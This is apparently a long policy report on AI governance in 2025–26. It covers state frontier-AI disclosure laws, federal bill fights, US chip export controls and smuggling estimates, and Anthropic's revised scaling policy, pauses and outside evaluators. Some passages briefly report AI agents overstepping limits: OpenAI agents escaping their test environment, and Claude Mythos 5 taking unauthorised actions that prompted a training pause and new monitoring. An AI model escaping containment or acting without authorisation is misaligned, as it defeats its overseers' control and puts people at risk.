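| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

California can fine Anthropic at most $1 million for one violation, which is about 15 minutes of the company's revenue at $35 billion a year. The EU could fine it about $1 billion. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but California's law does not let the state block a release.

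The thresholds measure computing power, so a model that reaches the same ability with less of it may fall below them. The Commission can deal with this by adding models individually.

Illinois has passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which copies California's disclosure duties almost exactly and adds a yearly outside audit. The developer pays the auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed auditing rules. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, therefore expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient.

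The Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026 for a stricter plan, under which outside reviewers would assess the catastrophic risks of leading models at least every 120 days and publish their findings. The state could not use the findings to stop development. Anthropic praised the plan, while OpenAI said the reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

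The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency laws are the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure also works well as a rule for a single market, since anyone in the world can read what a company publishes in California.

### What developers did before and after

Most leading developers published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, so the law can't have caused them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025.

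Companies were less reliable about publishing a safety report with each new model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before its model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card the following month. SB 53 requires developers to publish such a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

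The law has done less to improve the content of these documents. Bullock says that xAI's bare-bones framework, which describes its precautions in general terms, satisfies the law, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

The law gives outsiders a way to hold companies to their promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without precautions that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said its framework did not require them in that case.

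No one yet knows whether these laws have reduced harm. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment about six months after SB 53 took effect, but the law mainly requires disclosure and does not tell developers how to contain a model. SB 53's clearest effect so far has been on other legislators. New York and Illinois adopted similar disclosure rules, and a federal draft copied some of California's wording almost exactly.

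### The fight in Congress

That draft is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in 2026. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo regular audits. In return, for three years the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

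Bullock considers the draft the best federal plan so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He expects courts to read the override broadly enough to remove parts of Texas and Colorado law as well as the three frontier laws. It would also block stricter state laws that might otherwise pass in 2027–29. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a modest federal law could keep rules weak for years. Bullock would accept an override limited to the state duties that the federal law replaces.

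One argument for a federal law is that a federal agency can write technical standards and employ experts on a scale that Illinois cannot. Without such a law, the government may again use powers designed for something else, with no set process for the company, as it did against Fable 5.

Anthropic published its own legislative plan in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Amodei thinks transparency laws are no longer enough and that regulators should treat models like cars, aircraft or drugs, blocking any that fail strict safety tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that any override of state law should be "surgical".

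In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

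Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and would not need a licence. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*).

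On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
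- Every frontier developer admits outside evaluators, as Amodei had proposed in September.
- A speed limit, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Lifland modelled, prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law limits how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

These principles go further than the leaked bill. They apply to models that a company never sells, which an ordinary market rule doesn't cover, and they let the government act before a danger is imminent. Amodei has voluntarily put some of them into practice at Anthropic, but argues that a single company that doesn't follow them could put the public at risk.

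Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. President Trump may veto it, and an override would need two-thirds of each house. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

#### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear, and he used the same term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei responded to the first accusation by saying that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts small companies, and that start-ups are among its most important customers.

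The same safety rule can burden a small company much more than a large one. If outside audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.14% of its revenue on them, while a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. A revenue threshold protects start-ups below it, but a company just above it would still struggle. These costs could make the industry more concentrated, as happened in the drug industry after the 1962 drug law. Legislators could reduce the problem by charging developers in proportion to revenue and paying for the tests from a common fund.

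The leaked bill raises a different concern, that a company might use its influence to weaken the rules. Legislators can check for both kinds of capture by asking what a proposal would cost the company behind it and what it would cost a smaller rival.

Limits on pace would also affect competition with China. A Chinese developer that sells nothing in the United States could ignore them, while American companies would have to slow down wherever they sell. To address this, Amodei proposes combining the limits with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and better protection against the theft and distillation of American models.

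## Controlling exports of AI chips

Even a Chinese developer with no American customers needs advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. Since 2022 the US government has used this chokepoint to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get.

### The chokepoint, step by step

A few companies dominate each stage of making an AI chip:

- Design: American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most AI chips.
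- Manufacture: TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones.
- Memory: AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Most of it comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung.
- Equipment: chip factories need ASML's lithography machines from the Netherlands, Japanese machines that coat silicon with light-sensitive chemicals, and American machines for etching and inspection.

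A regulator has to decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely. The US uses total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. Some weaker chips also need a licence if they have high performance for their size, because a buyer could combine many of them.

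Most AI chips never pass through an American port. The American government controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign-made chip if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced factory does. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to make such a chip for a Chinese customer, even if the chip goes straight from Taiwan to China. It has good reason to obey because it depends on American machines and spare parts.

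The rule still failed badly at least once. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) from TSMC in breach of the controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, told factories to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they can show otherwise.

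### One government to adopt, several to work

The United States needed nobody's consent to adopt these controls. But if only American makers of chipmaking equipment had stopped selling to China, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could have taken many of their orders. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, at American urging, and in 2023 both the Netherlands and Japan restricted more types of equipment.

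The United States rewards governments that cooperate with its export controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, a later rule put worldwide controls on some chipmaking tools but created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls of their own. Companies in those countries therefore face less American paperwork.

Enforcing the controls requires help from even more countries. A chip can go legally from Taiwan to Malaysia and then illegally to China, and American officials can't search a Malaysian warehouse without Malaysia's permission. Singapore is prosecuting the head of a cloud company, who is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. The controls scored 2 to adopt and 3 to work because allies make the essential equipment, but the governments of the countries that chips pass through increasingly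 matter too.

### From 2022 to early 2026

| Date | Change | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | China needs licences for advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | A simpler performance limit; foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and on more foreign-made equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule plans licences for most of the world | Tighter, on paper |
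| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, needs a licence | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The government says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales can resume | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on rented computing power and on five more countries | Tighter |

BIS made several of the early changes in response to Nvidia's attempts to design around the limits. The 2022 limit depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold versions in China with slower links and nearly the same processing power. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) closed that gap. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but has fast memory, which makes it good at running trained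 models.

The Diffusion Rule would have sorted all countries into tiers, and drew protests from industry and allied governments. The Trump administration dropped it without a full replacement. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China in return for a 25% cut of the proceeds. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that such sales would be refused. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold to American users. Chinese buyers must also screen out unauthorised remote users.

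Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Only about 40,000 had arrived by November, according to an estimate in Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Until November, Chinese companies could legally use chips remotely that they could not legally buy. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies in Southeast Asia bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese customers.

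Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new rule, which says "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules said AI. Its main terms are:

- Remote access: anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides case by case.
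- Threshold: "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across linked ones.
- Existing customers: data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Recommender systems: the rule exempts commercial systems that suggest products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media.
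- Five countries: advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the company receiving them is American or has an American parent. Exporters that use this exemption must report to BIS.

BIS can also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. The rule has already taken effect, though comments on it are open until 19 January 2027.

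The threshold is low, at about 760 H100s or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which fill three racks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as linked if they pool their resources as a unified whole. A Chinese company might therefore stay under the threshold by renting smaller amounts from many unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training a frontier model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it could work for running one. The exemption for recommender systems is another weak point, because the same chips can train a language model and the data centre's operator has to know what its customer is using them for.

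The largest gap is in the United States itself, because the rule covers only exports. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government control this remote access.

The rule had quick effects. Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

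### How many chips get through

Nobody publishes figures on smuggling, so every estimate is indirect. The most detailed, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines two methods to estimate how many chips physically reached China by the end of 2025. It counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power.

Epoch AI uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that figure to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raises it to account for undetected cases. It assumes that investigators find about a quarter of the total, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gets about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number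 of chips each one sells, and gets about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 660,000, smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's AI computing power. The two methods give fairly similar results, but both rely on the same newspaper investigations.

Customs data give a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so this mismatch mainly shows that servers travel through other countries. Some of it comes from ordinary servers, which are legal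 to sell. Price is a stronger clue, because servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000–450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much.

SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, enough power to run about a million H100s and their cooling. Newer chips would do more computing with the same power. This estimate is higher than Epoch AI's middle estimate, but it also covers most of 2026.

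Even counting chips directly can be hard. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said that it had identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US government added Megaspeed to its export blacklist in late November 2026.

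Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The controls still limit supply, because smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, and buyers would not pay that if they could get enough chips legally. The two million H200s on order in January would have roughly doubled China's total AI computing power.

### What China can make itself

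Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei is now the main domestic alternative. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's output provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

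The controls on equipment and memory explain much of the difference. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, lacks ASML's best machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. The shortage of HBM limits Huawei even more. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of Samsung memory and smuggling more, and if it had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls on equipment and memory have therefore probably done more than the controls on finished chips, which can be smuggled.

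### A large gap in chips, a small gap in models

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, but Chinese models trail by only about seven months on average. CAISI (2026), the federal office that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% in scores between the two countries' best models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

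A follower needs less computing power than a leader because it can copy published methods and perhaps train on the leader's outputs. A country can also concentrate its scarce chips on a few models, leaving fewer for serving customers. Chip controls may therefore limit how many people use Chinese AI, or how many agents a Chinese company can run at once, more than they limit how capable its best model is. This shortage will matter more as companies come to use thousands of AI agents for research.

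Nobody knows how large the gap between US and Chinese models would be without the controls, because there is no country comparable to China that could show this, as Britain did for the 1962 drug law. The gap has persisted since 2023, which is consistent both with the controls having stopped China from catching up and with their having made little difference.

### Three aims that people confuse

| Aim | Evidence of success | What it implies about selling older chips |
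| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow a rival | The gap in computing power and models widens | Refuse |
| Reduce danger | Dangerous abilities spread more slowly, or the leader takes more care | Depends on how the leader uses its lead |
| Gain bargaining power | China gives something up in return | Offer to sell, at a price |

In September 2022, shortly before the first controls, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the November 2026 rule in similar terms, saying it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

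BIS justifies the rule by citing weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Slower access to computing power should delay some of those uses, but it does little to prevent loss of control, because the most capable models are American. Amodei wants tighter chip controls so that American companies have room to slow down. If a government adopts the controls but American developers use their lead to go faster, the risk at the frontier stays about the same.

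Using controls to bargain can conflict with both other aims, because the government must be willing to loosen them. Trump's H200 decision earned money for the Treasury but gave up part of the US lead. China can also bargain with export controls. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, after China threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need.

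### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) cites his comparison with American makers of telecoms equipment, who he says lost almost all of the world market because of US policy. On this view, if Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei earns less to spend on research and China stays dependent on American chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but the mechanism is real, and Huawei's output has nearly doubled in a year.

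There are three main replies. First, China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022. Second, its regulators banned purchases of the American H20 chip in 2025, ostensibly to favour domestic chips, as the Institute for Progress recounts. Third, Huawei is held back more by its lithography machines and its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than by money, and more customers would not improve either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

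In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, modelled two policies. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, the US government stops smuggling and unlicensed remote access and ends H200 sales. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under each policy.

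| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict policy | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. If it is entirely right, and Chinese output is certain to grow quickly under strict controls and slowly under a transactional policy, the gap in 2030 would be five to one under either policy. If controls make even slightly less difference to Chinese output than his argument assumes, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in 2030. They also leave it further ahead in 2027.

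Huang could still be right about the 2030s. Huawei plans to start stacking the processing layers of its AI chips in 2030 to make up for its weaker manufacturing, and China may have its own advanced lithography machines some time after that. Strict controls probably give the United States several years of advantage but leave it facing a stronger Chinese chip industry afterwards. The early advantage matters more to anyone who expects AI to transform the economy or the military balance before 2030.

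The self-sufficiency argument also applies much less to equipment than to chips. Selling China a chip takes a customer from Huawei, whereas selling China a lithography machine helps Huawei make more chips. A government could therefore sell older chips and refuse to sell the machines without contradicting itself. Selling the chips would mean giving up some American computing power. The Institute for Progress calculates that each H200 made for China uses factory capacity that could have produced 1.7 times as much performance in newer chips.

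### CoCom, encryption and satellites

Western governments have tried to keep technology from rivals before. In these cases, "harm" means the rival's ability to do what the controls were meant to prevent.

| | CoCom, 1949–94 | Encryption, 1990s | Satellites, from 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did practice change? | Western companies needed permission to sell listed goods to communist countries | US companies sold weakened software abroad | US-made satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets |
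| Did the control cause it? | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Did harm fall? | Probably, though Soviet industry had other problems | No clear sign | No clear sign |
| Did activity move elsewhere? | Some, through smuggling and lax members | Yes, to foreign software | Yes, to European manufacturers |
| Did others copy it? | Members acted jointly from the start | Few were as strict | No |

#### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal body of the United States and its allies that had no treaty and eventually had 17 members. Members agreed unanimously on lists of goods to control, and each enforced them under its own laws. The Soviet Union ended the Cold War far behind in computing, after decades of copying IBM machines. Central planning would have held it back anyway, so it is unknown how much of the gap was due to CoCom. Evasion was also extensive.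 In 1981 a Soviet officer spying for France revealed a large programme to buy and steal Western technology.

CoCom's members often disagreed. Its rules were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the extra restrictions and other members followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. He claimed much the same legal power over foreign companies that the US government now uses to control chips. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan gave up after five months. TSMC has more reason to obey than those companies did, because it cannot easily replace its American machines.

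In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines in the early 1980s that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the computer controls. The companies told officials the machines were a simpler type that the rules allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first believed Toshiba Machine's denial. After the story became public in 1987, Congress barred Toshiba Machine's goods from the United States for three years, and Japan tightened its export law. Soviet submarines did get quieter, but the Soviet navy had begun working on that before the machines arrived.

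The illegal export of machines the size of a house took several years and a whistleblower to uncover, and smuggled AI chips may be harder to detect because a server full of them fits in a van. The breach persuaded Japan to enforce its export controls more strictly, which might have taken much longer if the United States had not threatened Toshiba's American sales. The United States is now making a similar threat to countries that tolerate chip smuggling.

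#### Encryption

Vermeer's comparison of past technologies, described earlier, counted US controls on encryption exports as a failure. In the mid-1990s American companies could generally export only software with keys of at most 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 computers to find one of these keys in three and a half hours. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption freely, and a 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

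Encryption is more like model weights than chips. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models, but the November 2026 rule removed that requirement.

#### Satellites

In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of munitions, after allegations that American companies had helped China work out why its rockets were failing. Every sale, even to a close ally, then needed a licence from the State Department. European manufacturers offered satellites without American parts, which didn't need that licence, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007.

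According to industry figures, the American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue was about 63% before 1999 and about 42% in the years after. By another industry count, the American share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, but some of that decline probably happened before the law. The market also shrank after the telecoms bubble burst in 2000. Congress relaxed the rule in 2013, except for China. Chinese rockets had meanwhile become much more reliable without American customers.

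The satellite controls hurt American companies because Europeans could already make a good substitute. No country outside China sells an AI chip that is free of American technology, and according to Ansari's estimates, the concentration of manufacturing will probably protect this American advantage until some time in the 2030s. Licences for Brazil, Malaysia and the other three countries on the November list give their data centre companies a reason to want a chip without American technology, and Huawei is the most likely supplier.

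## Company safety pledges, made alone or with rivals

An AI company can slow its own development without anyone else's agreement. But if its rivals carry on, it may lose customers without making the world much safer. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting the industry's best-known safety pledge in February 2026.

### Anthropic's old promise and its new one

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then promises. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would not train or release it without matching safeguards. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

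In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) describes mixed results. The old policy pushed the company to build filters, switched on in May 2025, that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic found it hard to tell when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended.

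One company also seemed unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites RAND researchers who judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic's own plan includes keeping records of all its important development work, testing its models' behaviour systematically and publishing a risk report that an outsider reviews. Its far more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including foreign governments that might steal the model and the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a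 catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone.

Appendix A of the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic in the lead | It has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in line with its industry-wide recommendations, and to delay development and deployment as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
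| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable frontier models, as far as it can judge, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it does |
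| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could do the same at similar or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

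Anthropic's two promises to delay also leave out a likely situation, in which Anthropic and two competitors build highly capable models within a few months of each other and one competitor is careless. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly in the lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

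#### For and against the change

Anthropic argues, as firm A could in the two-firm game, that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also says it could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily. The new policy is at least more honest than that would have been.

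There are some good arguments against withdrawing the promise. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it withdrew the promise. Its reasoning also fits some risks better than others. In the earlier example of five developers whose disasters were independent of one another, each careful developer lowered the overall risk whatever the others did, as long as nobody sped up. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions in Appendix A apply, though it admits that it will often lack the information to know.

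A lone pause might move governments more than rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* suggests that this restraint, more than the hacking ability alone, alarmed officials. The head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute in response. The effect on other companies could go either way, because they can copy weaker promises as well as stronger ones. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

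Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions whether a company has to be at the frontier to set an example. Amodei concedes that a company behind the frontier can do so to some extent, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks leading also draws rivals into a faster race, which is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate.

### What Anthropic did alone in autumn 2026

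OpenAI announced a slowdown before Anthropic did. On 18 August it said it was pausing some model work because its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it had no need to slow down. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

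Rivals can't respond to a pause that they don't know about. This is one reason why outside evaluators matter.

#### Outside evaluators

In October Anthropic began carrying out its promise to admit outside evaluators, starting with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

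Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR fits this description better than Accenture, which has a business unit devoted to selling services built on Anthropic's models.

#### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

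On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pre-training and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. There was no outside check on the delay or its terms that would settle the question. A few weeks earlier, an outside group had said that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*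 (2026).

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of waiting. The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays only the training run and continues its research. Researchers can keep testing ideas on existing models in December, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. It also measures only time, so it would not include the benefit if the delay prevented somebody from stealing the weights.

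The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was speeding up its own development. Lifland expects it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The waits have a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes that developers use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable and that an independent auditor check their figures.

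| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an AI-driven surge in progress | Larsen and Dean |

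All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't independently confirm one another. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Only the last measure in the table comes close to adding that much time, and it would do so only if the other leading developers followed it too.

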